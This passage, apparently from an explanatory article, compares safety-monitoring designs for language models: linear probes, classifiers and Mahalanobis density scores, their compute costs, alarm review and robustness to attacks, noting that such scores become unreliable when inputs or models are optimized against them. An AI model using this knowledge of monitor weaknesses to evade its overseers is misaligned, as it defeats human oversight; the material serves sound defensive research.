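| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly saves computation, but its lead in robustness is uncertain because its vulnerability rate is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. Some companies are willing to use much more computation. OpenAI monitors all tool use in its public release of GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment, "with significant compute cost".

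A full Mahalanobis score takes about 4,000 times as many operations as a linear probe at the same layer, but both take little computation compared with the language model, so computation is a weak reason to choose between them. They differ more in how their alarms can be reviewed. The second check on a probe's alarm can use the same definition of harm as the probe, but a density alarm comes without a definition of harm to check against. Any of these scores can become unreliable when someone optimizes inputs or models against it.

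Neither Google's nor Anthropic's system uses a density score, but one could provide a second way to select traffic for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and classifier were more independent of each other than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. A density score might add independent information too, though nobody appears to have tested one in such a system. If it sent an extra 0.5% of traffic to a 4-billion-parameter guard model, the extra checks would add 0.25% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter language model, and scoring every token would add another 0.2%. Whether the score is worth adding would then depend on how many additional failures the guard model or a human reviewer confirmed.
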